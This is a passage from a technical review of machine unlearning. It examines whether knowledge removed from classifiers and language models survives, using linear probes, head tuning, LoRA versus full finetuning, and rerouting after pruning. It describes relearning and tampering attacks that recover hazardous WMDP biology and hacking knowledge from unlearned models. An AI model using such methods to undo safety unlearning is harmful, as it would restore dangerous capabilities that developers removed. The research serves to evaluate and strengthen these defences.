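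Head distillation took 6.2 seconds, and afterwards the model labelled no picture in the forget set correctly. Jeon and colleagues also ran a membership inference attack, which tries to tell whether a picture was in the training data. On that test, head distillation came closer to a retrained control than any of the five established methods they compared it with, and its output probabilities were the second closest to the control's. Anyone judging by outputs would have ranked it among the best methods available, although it left every feature unchanged.

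The established methods had a similar weakness. Jeon and colleagues gave each unlearned model a new, randomly initialised output layer and trained only that layer on 2 per cent of the training data, about 1,000 pictures, of which roughly 100 would show the forgotten class. On test pictures of that class, the retrained control reached at most 41 per cent. Models unlearned with random labels exceeded 82 per cent, as did those unlearned with SalUn, a variant that changes only the weights most important to the forget set. All the new layers were trained on labelled examples of the class, so 41 per cent is about what they could learn from those examples alone. The remaining difference of more than 41 points came from features that unlearning had left in place.

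*An Illusion of Unlearning?* (Gao, Unal and colleagues, 2026) explains how a new output layer can bring knowledge back. In a thoroughly trained classifier, the output weights for each class point toward the average features of that class. After unlearning, this is still true of the retained classes, but the weights for the forgotten class point elsewhere, even though its features still form a distinct group. When Gao and colleagues restricted existing unlearning methods to the last layer, the models' outputs showed about as much forgetting as they did without the restriction.

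They also trained *linear probes*, which are output layers used to measure what the features contain. The table gives the probes' percentage accuracy on the forgotten classes. The four unlearned models' own outputs were less than 6 per cent accurate in every column.

| Model | CIFAR-10, 1 class forgotten | CIFAR-100, 1 class forgotten | Tiny-ImageNet, 20 classes forgotten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0 | 75.0 | 66.1 |
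| Retrained control | 77.4 | 85.2 | 30.4 |
| Random labels | 92.5 | 79.0 | 57.8 |
| SalUn | 92.6 | 77.8 | 56.5 |
| SCRUB | 74.8 | 72.4 | 56.9 |
| Gradient ascent with retain-set training | 67.1 | 67.2 | 54.7 |

Gao and colleagues conclude that linear probing can recover nearly the original accuracy, but results relative to the control vary by dataset and unlearning method. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, all four unlearned models beat the control by 24 to 27 points, which is strong evidence that the features survived. On CIFAR-10, only random labels and SalUn beat it, by about 15 points. SCRUB and gradient ascent fell below it, so a probe accuracy of 67 or 75 per cent on this dataset is not evidence of retained knowledge.

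On CIFAR-100 the control outscored even the original model, so the probe can learn a single new class from scratch too easily for the test to be useful. The probe may also have assigned too many images to that class, since the control's accuracy on the other 99 classes fell from 76.0 to 74.1 per cent with the new layer.

A probe's accuracy depends on its setup as much as on the model, so it means little unless the same probe is also run on a retrained model. Yong and colleagues probed a ResNet-18 that had unlearned the airplane class of CIFAR-10, training the probe for ten epochs at a low learning rate. Their retrained control reached only 45.1 per cent, compared with 77.4 in Gao and colleagues' experiment, perhaps because the shorter, slower training gave the probe less chance to learn the class from scratch. Several unlearning methods still scored well above the control. SSD, which dampens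 the weights most important to the forget set, scored 70.2 per cent, and POUR-P scored 83.4, although it was designed to act on the features themselves. SCRUB scored 46.0, about the same as the control.

Both groups therefore found no surplus after SCRUB on CIFAR-10, but on Tiny-ImageNet SCRUB's surplus was as large as that of random labels. A method's success on a small dataset does not reliably predict how much knowledge it leaves behind on a larger one.

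### Probes at earlier layers

A probe can be attached to any layer, and one on an earlier layer may succeed where a head on the last layer fails. In the three-fact toy model, a head above the damaged matrix receives only zeros for question three, while a probe below the matrix still receives (0, 0, 1). Later layers can also keep the information in a form that a linear head can't read. For example, if they encode a yes-or-no answer in whether two features have the same sign, no weighted sum of those features can extract it, but a simpler encoding may exist a few layers earlier.

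Jeon and colleagues measure the whole depth of the network. At each layer $\ell$ they estimate the information $I_\ell$ that the activations carry about whether a picture belongs to the forget set. To do so they freeze the layers up to $\ell$ and train fresh copies of the later ones, which can extract more than a linear probe. Their index compares the unlearned model ($u$) with the original ($o$) and the retrained control ($r$):

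$$\mathrm{IDI}=\frac{\sum_\ell \big(I_\ell^{u}-I_\ell^{r}\big)}{\sum_\ell \big(I_\ell^{o}-I_\ell^{r}\big)}.$$

A value of 0 matches the control and 1 matches the original. Head distillation scores 1 by construction. On CIFAR-10, SalUn scored 0.94 and SCRUB −0.06. On the much larger ImageNet-1K, with five classes forgotten, SCRUB scored 0.52. The linear probes showed the same deterioration with scale.

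The best-known probes of unlearned language models date from early 2024 and are now mostly of historical interest. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) introduced multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and hacking, along with an unlearning method. The method, called CUT in an early version of the paper, works like RMU but pushes the activations toward a direction associated with being a novice instead of a random one. CUT lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy on the biology questions from 65.5 to 29.3 per cent, where random guessing would score 25. The researchers then trained a linear probe at every layer on half the questions and tested it on the other half. The probes did only slightly better than chance, which the researchers took as a sign that CUT does not merely hide the knowledge. According to Reisizadeh and colleagues, the paper also reports good results for RMU under linear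 probing.

That inference was too strong. Deeb and Roger later finetuned a model unlearned with RMU on some facts and recovered most of its accuracy on others. They used a different model and different data, but their result shows that a failed linear probe is weak evidence that knowledge is gone.

*Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (Lynch, Guo et al., 2024) reports the opposite result on a different model. It studies "Who's Harry Potter", a Llama 2 chat model that other researchers had finetuned on Harry Potter text with the names and places replaced by generic terms. When asked to continue a passage, this model produced far less Potter material than the original. Lynch and colleagues trained linear probes at each layer on two-option trivia questions. The probes found the correct answer to easy questions as well as they did in the original Llama 2, and nearly as well for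 hard questions.

However, the unlearned model itself answered such questions nearly as well as the original, so the probes had to find little knowledge that was missing from its answers. The wrong options in the easy questions were also less plausible and less related to Harry Potter, so a probe could do well by picking whichever option sounded more like the books.

In 2026, Reisizadeh and colleagues tested RMU with a different kind of probe, a decoder trained at each layer to write out the answer in words. They started each decoder from the model's own output layer, trained it on 80 per cent of the forget set and tested it on the rest. On the biology questions, rewritten without answer options, models unlearned with NPO gave almost no hazardous information in their outputs, but decoders on earlier layers still extracted a substantial amount. RMU models leaked more than NPO models in this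 test, although they scored lower on the multiple-choice version.

One example concerns the year Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish. A Llama 2 model unlearned with NPO answered 2004, but the decoder at layer 28, three layers below the last, gave the correct year, 2005.

They present this as a case where linear probes miss what a generative probe finds. But as they define it, their decoder is also a single linear layer. It chooses among all the tokens in the vocabulary at each step of the answer, whereas the linear probes choose once among four letters. It is also larger, with about 131 million weights for Llama 2. A layer this large can learn a good deal from its own training data.

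Testing on held-out questions only partly removes that worry. TOFU's forget set in this experiment has 400 questions about 20 invented authors. If the split is by question, as the description suggests, the decoder has trained on other facts about nearly every author in the test. For news, a similar split of 100 questions leaves 20 for testing. Running the same decoders on a model that never saw the forget set would show how much they learned from their own training.

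### Could the probe have learned the answer itself?

This objection is older than research on unlearning in language models. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, addressed it with probes that identified parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They also trained the same probes on a *control task*, which assigned each word a random part of speech. ELMo could not have learned these labels, so a probe could only memorise them. A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on the real task and 71.2 on the control task. A probe with an extra hidden layer scored 97.3 and 92.8, so its high accuracy on the real task is weak evidence of what ELMo had learned.

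The gap between the two scores, called *selectivity*, is still a standard check, according to a recent review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). But the score on the random task does not depend only on the probe, because the probe can memorise a label for each word only if the activations identify the word. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the method on similar grounds, after a probe that had appeared highly selective in other tests scored 74.5 per cent on random labels.

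Control tasks are most useful when the test repeats items from training, as it did for Hewitt and Liang's words. If the test covers facts the probe didn't train on, random answers can't carry over, so every probe scores at chance on the control task. Testing on held-out facts addresses the objection more directly, provided they are independent of the training facts, as in Deeb and Roger's design. The GPT-2 scoring head suits this approach because it scores every answer option with the same weights, so it can learn from some questions what marks a correct answer in others.

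An output layer cannot learn to name a class without examples, so when an image classifier has forgotten a whole class, the new layer must be trained on examples of that class. The test then needs a control model, retrained without the class, to separate knowledge that survived unlearning from what the new layer learned from those examples.

*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) describes a stricter design, using sequences generated by an artificial grammar. Several rules can expand the same symbol, and finetuning deletes some of them. The researchers train a linear probe to identify the symbol from sequences that use only the kept rules, so the probe cannot learn the deleted rules itself. They then test it on sequences where a deleted rule expands the symbol. The probe succeeds only if the model represents the symbol in the same way under both kinds of rule.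 If it fails, the information may be gone, or the model may just encode it differently for the deleted rules.

### Why the frozen body matters

LoRA and full finetuning change the model's features. If the model then gives an answer it had lost, the answer may have been in the final features before finetuning, or finetuning may have repaired a lower layer that feeds them. Comparing the model with a retrained control can show that something survived unlearning, but not which of these happened.

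Head tuning doesn't change the features the model computes for a question. If the new layer answers held-out questions better than the same kind of layer does on a retrained control, the features must still have contained the extra information after unlearning. The 27-point surplus on Tiny-ImageNet after random-label unlearning can be read this way. If Gao and colleagues had trained every weight, some of that surplus might have come from features that finetuning repaired.

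The same restriction prevents head tuning from recovering knowledge that doesn't reach the output layer, such as the two facts that depend on the shared weight $g$ in the earlier toy model.

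## Does low-rank adaptation recover more than full finetuning?

LoRA and full finetuning can both repair damage that head tuning cannot. In models that had unlearned some of TOFU's invented authors, Yoon and colleagues report "faster and more effective recovery" with LoRA than with full finetuning. One might expect full finetuning to recover at least as much, since it can produce every model that LoRA can.

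In that comparison, LoRA's learning rate was 50 times higher than full finetuning's, so the result may reflect the settings more than the method. Two other studies used both kinds of finetuning, but one measured changes in activations rather than recovered answers, and the other varied the data and the length of training along with the method.

### Recovering the names of invented authors

In the TOFU experiment described earlier, Yoon and colleagues made the model unlearn ten authors by gradient ascent, NPO or SCRUB, then finetuned it on either the same-wording set or the same-author set. They measured how similar each set's wording was to the target questions by counting the single-character edits needed to turn one text into the other, on a scale where 1 means identical. The same-wording set scored 0.45 and the same-author set 0.23. A name counted as recovered only if the full, exact name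 appeared in the answer. There were ten names, so each counts for 10 percentage points.

The retrained control model had learned only the other 190 authors. When finetuned on each dataset and tested after 11, 23, 35 and 47 steps, it never produced a target name, even with the same-author set, which contains the names. So the unlearned models recovered the names they produced, rather than learning them from the finetuning data.

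The main experiments used LoRA for both unlearning and finetuning. SCRUB suppressed the names sooner than the other two methods but was easier to reverse, and finetuning on the same-wording set could bring back all of the names. To compare LoRA with full finetuning, Yoon and colleagues unlearned the authors by training all the weights, then finetuned the resulting models either with LoRA or in full. The same-wording set again restored more names than the same-author set, for all three unlearning methods and both kinds of finetuning. They report LoRA's advantage over full finetuning as a general finding, without singling out any unlearning method.

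Another experiment by Yoon and colleagues suggests why a small correction can be enough. Answers in TOFU tend to begin with a stock phrase such as "The full name of the author is", and unlearning suppressed this phrase much more than the name that follows it. When they supplied the phrase, the unlearned model completed it with the right name about 90 per cent of the time. Finetuning therefore had little to repair beyond the phrase, which the target answers share, and a low-rank correction could restore many names at once. But full finetuning can make the same correction, so this doesn't explain why LoRA would do better.

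### A fifty-fold difference in learning rate

Yoon and colleagues trained for up to 47 steps with each method, using a learning rate of 0.0001 for LoRA and 0.000002 for full finetuning. Different rates are reasonable because LoRA usually works best at a higher rate. But the comparison is fair only if each rate is close to the best for its method, or if training lasts long enough for the slower method to catch up.

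In the three-fact toy model, full finetuning with a step size of 0.5 brings the zeroed weight back to 0.97 in five steps. With a step size 50 times smaller, the weight reaches 0.05 after five steps and 0.38 after 47, and takes about 345 steps to reach 0.97. Both runs train the same parameters on the same data. At step 47, the first run would look both faster and more effective, although both eventually reach the same weight. Yoon and colleagues' two adjectives may likewise describe a single difference in speed.

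A rough calculation suggests that their full finetuning was short of room. AdamW, the optimizer they used, rescales gradients so that one step changes a weight by roughly the learning rate at most. In 47 steps a weight could therefore move about

$$47\times 0.000002\approx 0.0001.$$

Full unlearning with NPO and SCRUB used a learning rate of 0.000005, enough to cover the same distance in about 19 steps. Unlearning ran for 50 steps in the main experiments. If it also ran for 50 steps here, full finetuning could not have returned the weights to their original values, even by the most direct path. This limitation was smaller for gradient ascent, because unlearning and full finetuning used the same rate. Full finetuning could still recover some knowledge after all three unlearning methods, because a model can give the right name without returning to its original weights.

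LoRA's weights did not move 50 times as far, because LoRA's correction is a product of two matrices. At the first step $B$ is zero, so only $B$ changes, by about 0.0001 per entry. Suppose that finetuning used rank 8 and $\alpha=32$, as the LoRA unlearning did, and that $A$ began with the default values in Hugging Face's software. For a matrix with 4,096 inputs, those are random numbers between −1/64 and 1/64, with a typical size of 0.009. The change in one entry of $W$ is then about

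$$\frac{32}{8}\sum_{l=1}^{8}B_{il}A_{lj}\ \approx\ 4\times 0.0001\times\sqrt{8}\times 0.009\ \approx\ 0.00001.$$

This is five times the 0.000002 of full finetuning, and the difference can grow once $A$ starts to change too. By this estimate, LoRA took larger steps from the start, but the gap in step size was much smaller than the gap in learning rates.

Other evidence also suggests that 0.000002 was low. When Yoon and colleagues finetuned Zephyr, Llama 2 and Llama 3 on other benchmarks, they used 0.00001, five times higher, and mentioned no adapter. They also found that the training budget had distorted a similar comparison in BLUR, an earlier benchmark. BLUR finetuned unlearned models on texts that were closely related, loosely related or unrelated to the lost knowledge, and scored each model after one pass through its text. Because the texts differed in length, some models received more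 updates than others. When Yoon and colleagues gave every model the same number of steps and took its best score along the way, most of the advantage of closely related text disappeared.

Taking the best score is enough when comparing datasets, where the learning rate is the same throughout, but not when comparing LoRA with full finetuning. It corrects for a method that peaks early and then declines, but not for one that is still improving when training stops.

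Yoon and colleagues suggest that LoRA recovers names more quickly because its updates are restricted to a few low-rank parameters. That may be true, but their experiment can't separate this effect from that of larger steps. Running full finetuning at several higher learning rates would have tested this directly.

### Which changes in the activations come back

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, compare LoRA and full finetuning by applying principal component analysis to the activations of Llama 3.1 8B on the forget set. Xu and colleagues also use this method, but Xiao, Xu and colleagues look well beyond the top two directions. The first few directions, which account for most of the variation, are called *dominant components*, and the many others, along which the activations vary little, are called *minor components*.

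A layer with two activations might have the values (3, 3), (−3, −3), (1, −1) and (−1, 1) on four words. The variance is 9 along the diagonal where both activations rise together and 1 along the other diagonal. The first diagonal is the dominant component, with 90 per cent of the variance.

For each component, Xiao and colleagues measure how much of the shift caused by unlearning is reversed by finetuning. If $h_o$, $h_u$ and $h_r$ are the activations in the original, unlearned and finetuned models, and $v_k$ is the direction of component $k$, then

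$$\text{recovery ratio}_k=\frac{\langle h_u-h_r,\,v_k\rangle}{\langle h_u-h_o,\,v_k\rangle}.$$

A ratio of 0 means finetuning reversed none of the shift from unlearning along that direction, and 1 means it reversed all of it. Unlearning mostly shifted the dominant components. Finetuning often reversed more than 90 per cent of that shift, but it reversed much less of the shift in the minor components.

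They derive an approximate rule for this pattern:

$$\text{recovery ratio}_k\approx 1-e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T},$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance along the component, $T$ is the number of finetuning steps and $c$ is a constant. In the two-activation example, by the time the dominant component has recovered 90 per cent of its shift, the minor one has recovered about 23 per cent. It needs nine times as many steps to reach 90. Dominant components reflect features that many texts share, so different finetuning examples push them in the same direction. Minor components are more specific to individual texts, and the pushes tend to cancel.

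With small steps, doubling the learning rate has about the same effect as doubling $T$, so the learning rate also affects recovery through $c$. Two methods with different learning rates can therefore show different amounts of recovery after the same number of steps, even if the number and arrangement of trainable parameters make no difference.

Xiao and colleagues found this pattern with full finetuning, then checked it with LoRA at ranks 8, 16, 32 and 64 for four unlearning methods (gradient ascent, NPO, RMU and *MLP Breaking*). MLP Breaking pushes the outputs of a layer's feed-forward part away from their original direction. In every case, unlearning changed the dominant components most, and those components also recovered most. The LoRA check matters because the derivation assumes that training can move activations about equally easily in all directions, and a low-rank correction may not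 satisfy that assumption.

This is evidence that LoRA and full finetuning reverse the same kind of change. It doesn't show that they restore the same number of answers, because the recovery ratio measures activations and the LoRA experiments report no accuracies. Two models could each recover 90 per cent of the shift in every dominant component and still differ in the minor components, which may hold the details of particular facts. It is also unclear whether these runs used LoRA for the unlearning, the finetuning or both, and each setup would test something different.

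The components affect accuracy, at least under full finetuning. Xiao and colleagues modified MLP Breaking to ignore 32 directions in the activations when it unlearned questions about hacking. Finetuning on some of the questions then brought accuracy on the others to 31.6 per cent when the ignored directions were the dominant ones, and to 37.6 per cent when they were random.

### Comparisons on a hazardous-biology benchmark

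Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, tested many more unlearned models, 65 in total. They used eight unlearning methods to remove knowledge tested by WMDP's biology questions from Llama 3 8B Instruct, and saved eight versions of the model during unlearning with each method. The remaining model was already published. They then tried to recover the knowledge with five kinds of prompting and six kinds of tampering with a model's activations or weights, including LoRA and full finetuning.

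For each model, Che and colleagues took the better result of LoRA and full finetuning. This result equalled or exceeded the best of the five prompting methods on 64 of the 65 models, and a private prompting method from the UK AI Security Institute on 60. These results show that finetuning recovers more than prompting, but not which kind of finetuning was responsible. Che and colleagues write only that LoRA and full finetuning "performed differently".

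They also checked whether the methods succeeded on the same models. By this measure, LoRA resembled full finetuning less than prompting resembled interfering with the activations. Different runs of full finetuning also differed from one another, so the settings may explain part of the difference from LoRA.

Che and colleagues ran several versions of each kind of finetuning, with widely varying data, batch sizes, learning rates and numbers of steps. The longest LoRA runs had twice as many steps as the longest full run. (Che and colleagues write that all runs stayed within 16 steps, but their list of settings includes runs of 25 and 50.) They wanted to find out how much knowledge some form of tampering could recover. A varied set of attacks suits that purpose better than a matched pair, but it can't show whether LoRA or full finetuning recovers more.

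One result counts against the idea that LoRA is always faster. A single step of full finetuning on biology papers without hazardous content raised accuracy by more than 25 percentage points for six of the eight unlearning methods. The learning rate was more than ten times that of Yoon and colleagues' full finetuning. One step on such papers can hardly teach a model the answers, but it may repair a general ability to handle biology questions as well as restore specific facts. A retrained control would have helped separate these two effects. Either way, full finetuning at a high enough learning rate can undo much of the effect of unlearning almost immediately.

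### When LoRA did the unlearning

Unlearning methods can themselves use LoRA, which may affect how easily finetuning reverses them. Che and colleagues followed each method's original implementation, so three of the eight used LoRA. The table shows accuracy on the biology questions for the best version of each unlearned model, before and after the most effective tampering. Before unlearning, the model scored 70 per cent.

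| Unlearning method | Used LoRA? | Before tampering (%) | After tampering (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELM | Yes | 24 | 71 |
| Gradient difference | Yes | 25 | 67 |
| Representation rerouting | Yes | 26 | 66 |
| RepNoise | No | 29 | 65 |
| RMU with adversarial training | No | 32 | 64 |
| PB&J | No | 31 | 64 |
| RMU | No | 26 | 57 |
| TAR | No | 28 | 36 |

All three models unlearned with LoRA finished above all five of the others. If LoRA made no difference, chance would put those three on top in one of every 56 orderings. But the methods also differ in many other ways. TAR was designed to resist finetuning and left the model barely fluent, while RMU restricted training in a different way, by updating only three layers. Representation rerouting also finished just one point above RepNoise. The table is a reason to test the effect of unlearning with LoRA, but it doesn't establish that there is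 one.

A better test would apply one unlearning method twice, with LoRA and without, and stop both versions at the same forget-set accuracy and the same damage to other abilities. Xiao and colleagues' results show how much the starting point can matter. They measured how many points finetuning added to the accuracy of two hardened versions of MLP Breaking on the hacking questions. In their main results, the gains differed by 11.3 points, but one version started at 20.2 per cent accuracy and the other at 25.9. When they chose versions that both started near 24 per cent, the difference fell to 6.6 points.

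LoRA unlearning is no obstacle if the developer publishes the frozen weights $W$ and the correction as separate files. Anyone can then load $W$ alone and get the original model back without finetuning. This is not recovery in any interesting sense, because the published files still contain the knowledge. An experiment on recovery should therefore merge the correction into the weights before finetuning, and should not continue training the same adapter. Otherwise training can bring the knowledge back just by shrinking the correction toward zero.

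Merging removes the easy way out but leaves a subtler advantage. If unlearning added a correction of rank 8 to a matrix, then another correction of rank 8 can cancel it exactly:

$$\Big(W+\frac{\alpha}{r}BA\Big)+\frac{\alpha}{r}(-B)A=W.$$

If a model was unlearned with rank-8 LoRA, LoRA finetuning at rank 8 or above can recover the original model if it adapts the same matrices. It usually can't do so after unlearning that changed all the weights, because that change will have a much higher rank. Full finetuning can reverse either kind of change. A comparison on models unlearned with LoRA could therefore give LoRA finetuning an advantage that it would lose if unlearning had changed all the weights.

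Yoon and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing LoRA and full finetuning on models whose unlearning had updated all the weights. They found those models were still vulnerable to the same-wording set, so LoRA unlearning can't be the reason the names came back.

### What a fair comparison would need

A fair comparison would start both methods from the same unlearned model, with any unlearning adapter merged into its weights. It would also apply both methods to a control model retrained without the forgotten data, since a learning rate that speeds up recovery may also speed up learning the material for the first time. Both methods should use the same finetuning data, batch size and order of examples.

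The researchers would then tune the learning rate separately for each method. They could try rates about a factor of three apart, extending the range until the best rate is no longer at its edge. Yoon and colleagues' two rates would be single points in such a search. LoRA also has more settings to tune, including the rank, the scale $\alpha$ and the choice of matrices, which gives it more chances for a lucky result. Giving both methods the same number of trials helps reduce this advantage, as does choosing the settings on some of the forgotten facts and reporting recovery on others.

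Training should continue until both methods stop improving, with regular tests along the way. In one of Yoon and colleagues' runs, the model recovered 20 per cent of the names after 11 steps, 80 per cent after 23 and 70 per cent after 35 and 47, so the final score would understate recovery by one name. But the best score in a long run can be partly luck. A fifth of Xiao and colleagues' 203 hacking questions is about 41, and a model that guesses among four options will typically score 7 points above or below 25 per cent on that many questions. The highest of many scores will probably be a lucky one. Xiao and colleagues reduce this problem by averaging over ten epochs before they take the maximum, and by scoring the probability that the model gives to the right answer instead of counting correct answers.

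The comparison also has to account for damage to other abilities, because a high learning rate may recover more forgotten facts while making the model worse at everything else. Suppose LoRA recovers 60 per cent of the lost names and raises the model's loss on ordinary text by 10 per cent, while full finetuning recovers 50 per cent and raises it by 2 per cent. Full finetuning might also reach 60 per cent with the same damage. Xiao and colleagues already use loss on Wikipedia text to decide when to stop unlearning, and the same limit could apply to finetuning. Plotting recovery against damage for every learning rate would be better, because the result would not depend on one chosen limit.

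Finetuning can also improve other abilities, since unlearning often harms them. When Yoon and colleagues repeated the BLUR experiments, finetuning on "Lorem ipsum" filler text restored answers about Harry Potter about as well as finetuning on text about Harry Potter. A run on filler text would therefore be a useful baseline for both LoRA and full finetuning. The two methods could then be compared at their best learning rates and at equal damage, after subtracting each one's gain from filler. If LoRA still recovered more, its restriction to low-rank changes would be a likely cause.

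## Does knowledge return by a route around the removed part?

Even a fair comparison of LoRA and full finetuning would show only how much knowledge each brings back, not how it returns. A model may recover from an ablation by *rerouting*, in which parts of the network that the ablation left alone come to carry the knowledge. Training may also have restored the ablated weights themselves.

Suppose an ablation sets to zero the weights a model uses to name Paris as the capital of France, and after finetuning the model names Paris again. Finetuning may have moved those weights away from zero (*regrowth*), strengthened a second, weaker way to produce the answer that the ablation missed (*amplification*), or stored the fact in neurons that had nothing to do with Paris (*takeover*). Amplification and takeover are both forms of rerouting. The remaining possibility, *self-repair*, needs no training.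 The ablation immediately changes the input to later layers, and their response can make up for part of the loss.

Whether knowledge returns by regrowth or rerouting matters to anyone who publishes a model. Deleting the neurons from the published file prevents regrowth, because nothing is left to regrow, but it does not stop rerouting.

### A spare path in the toy model

The three-fact toy model from earlier stored each fact in one diagonal entry of a matrix. Now give the third question a second path, through a neuron that reads the question with weight $a$ and writes the answer with weight $b$:

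$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&w\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0\\0\\b\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0&0&a\end{pmatrix}.$$

The score for answer three is $w+ab$, where $w$ comes from the main path and $ab$ from the spare path. Let $w=0.91$ and $a=b=0.3$, so the spare path adds 0.09 and the total is 1. An ablation that sets $w$ to zero leaves a score of 0.09. If an answer counts only when its score is above 0.5, the model has lost the fact.

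We now finetune on question three with the same loss and step size as before, but hold $w$ at zero. The gradient on $a$ is the error times $b$, and the gradient on $b$ is the error times $a$. The spare path's score rises from 0.09 to 0.19, 0.38, 0.65, 0.90 and 0.99 in five steps. Finetuning has amplified the spare path without using the removed weight.

If $w$ is free to change, it regrows while the spare path strengthens. The score reaches 1 with $w$ at about 0.70 and the spare path at about 0.30. Regrowth therefore supplies most of the answer and amplification of the spare path supplies the rest, but we can't measure this split by testing only the model's answers.

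Takeover follows the same equations from a different starting point. If the second neuron never carried the fact, its weights for this question might be $a=b=0.01$. Its score then takes 13 steps to pass 0.9, compared with five for the spare path, but both scores end at 1. If $a=b=0$, the gradients are zero and the score never changes.

We can also use the finetuning data to distinguish amplification from takeover. If questions two and three share a spare path, finetuning on question two alone can bring back answer three, as it did earlier with the shared weight $g$. A neuron that never carried fact three can only learn it from data that teach it. So if the lost facts returned after finetuning on data that omit them, with the removed weights held at zero, that would be good evidence that a copy survived elsewhere.

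### Neurons that cannot regrow

Full finetuning cannot regrow a neuron that has lost its bias and all its connections, and the gradients show why. Take a neuron that computes $h=\varphi(u\cdot x+c)$ from its input $x$ and adds $hv$ to the layer's output. Here $u$ holds its incoming weights, $c$ is its bias, $v$ holds its outgoing weights and $\varphi$ is the activation function. If $\delta$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output, then

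$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial v}=h\,\delta,\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial u}=(v\cdot\delta)\,\varphi'(u\cdot x+c)\,x,\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial c}=(v\cdot\delta)\,\varphi'(u\cdot x+c).$$

If a neuron's $u$, $c$ and $v$ are set to zero, $h=0$ because GPT-2's activation function gives $\varphi(0)=0$. The gradient on $v$ is zero because $h=0$, and the gradients on $u$ and $c$ are zero because $v=0$. The neuron therefore stays at zero however long training runs, and any recovery must come from other neurons.

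An ablated neuron stays at zero during finetuning only if the ablation removes its incoming weights $u$, its bias and its outgoing weights $v$. If the ablation removes only $v$, the activation $h$ still responds to the input, so $v$ gets a gradient and regrows. If it removes only $u$ and the bias, $v$ still passes the error back, and $u$ regrows. A mask over individual weights, like the one Bayazit and colleagues used, rarely removes everything attached to a neuron.

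LoRA can sometimes revive a neuron that full finetuning cannot. When LoRA is applied to the matrix of outgoing weights, $A$ starts with random numbers, including in the dead neuron's column. The first training step changes $B$ in response to the neurons that are still active, which also gives the dead neuron small outgoing weights. Its output is still zero, but error can now flow back to it. If LoRA is also applied to the incoming matrix, the neuron can start responding to its input after the next step. The frozen weights stay at zero throughout. This holds for GPT-2's activation function. In Llama models, a neuron's activation is the product of two quantities computed from the input. When both are zero, each blocks the other's gradient, so the neuron stays dead under LoRA too.

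*Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) deliberately uses vanishing gradients. The method first trains on the forget set to find the neurons whose inputs rise. It then pushes those inputs far below zero, where the activation function is almost flat, so later finetuning gets only a weak gradient through those neurons. Unlike a fully zeroed neuron, a sealed one can reactivate if changes in earlier layers raise its input, and other neurons can still take over its role.

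### Half the neurons pruned

Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) report the most often cited result on rerouting in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*. They worked with small models that are now mainly of historical interest, including the 66-million-parameter DistilBERT. They trained it to mark the names of people, places and organisations in news text, then ranked its neurons by how differently they responded to place names and to other words. They set the weights of the top half to zero and retrained the model on the same task.

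Pruning reduced DistilBERT's F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, from 0.937 to 0.034. Retraining raised it to 0.915 after two epochs and 0.928 after eight. In one run, the F1 score for place names alone fell from 0.959 to 0.049, then rose to 0.941 after two epochs.

Lo and colleagues also found that the last layer's share of the most responsive neurons fell from 22 per cent before pruning to 9 per cent after pruning and retraining, while the fourth layer's share rose from 14 to 20 per cent. They conclude that the concept moved to earlier layers, into neurons that already represented something similar. One neuron that had responded to "Bronze" and "Egyptian" came to respond to "Maltese" and "Damascus".

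The quick recovery is weak evidence that old knowledge returned, because the model was retrained directly on the task. The training set has about 15,000 sentences with 7,140 labelled place names, and DistilBERT originally learned the task from it in three epochs. A useful control would be to take the pretrained DistilBERT before any training on the task, prune the same neurons and train it for two epochs. If it also reached 0.915, the recovery would just be ordinary learning in the remaining neurons.

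The pruned weights could also have grown back during retraining. Lo and colleagues don't say that they held these weights at zero, and they describe tracking the concept in pruned neurons during retraining. Their neuron numbers are also consistent with counting 768 features at the output of each layer, including the embeddings. Later layers take those features as input, so zeroing the weights that produce them would leave their outgoing connections intact, and error could still flow back to the zeroed weights.

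The shift between layers is hard to interpret. The measure ranks neurons against one another, so some always rank highest, whether or not the concept has returned. The pruned neurons also came disproportionately from the last layers. Pruning removed the neurons there that responded more to place names, which would shift the top-ranked neurons toward earlier layers even if the concept had not moved.

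Lo and colleagues pruned a random half of DistilGPT2's neurons to check whether the choice of neurons mattered. The table shows F1 scores averaged over three runs.

| DistilGPT2 | Before pruning | After pruning | Two epochs | Eight epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place-name neurons pruned | 0.434 | 0.385 | 0.454 | 0.507 |
| Random neurons pruned | 0.443 | 0.219 | 0.330 | 0.453 |

Random pruning did more damage than removing the neurons ranked most important. The ranking had therefore not identified the neurons DistilGPT2 depended on for this task. Most of the ability remained after those neurons were removed, so little of it had to return by another route.

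The two DistilGPT2 experiments also have different starting points. In the report on place-name pruning, the last layer had 26 per cent of the most responsive neurons before pruning and 8 per cent after retraining. In the report on random pruning, it had 7 per cent before and 28 per cent after. The "before" figures should be close, because both describe the same kind of model with nothing removed. Perhaps one set has its columns reversed. If it is the random-pruning set, random pruning would produce almost the same shift to earlier layers, and the shift would not be specific to the removed concept.

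### Compensation without training

Self-repair happens within a single pass through the network. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied it in a 7-billion-parameter language model, using prompts that call for a fact, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They replaced one attention layer's output with its output on other prompts, and measured each layer's direct contribution to the score of the model's top answer.

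Ablating layer 18 made the attention layer at 20 contribute more than it had in the intact model. This compensation was partial, and it was surprising because the model had been trained without dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training and so encourages the network to develop backups. Some later feed-forward layers, which normally lowered the top answer's score, lowered it less after the ablation.

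Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single attention heads, which are the separate units within an attention layer, and tested them on ordinary text. They define self-repair as

$$\text{self-repair}=\Delta\text{score}-\Delta\text{direct effect}.$$

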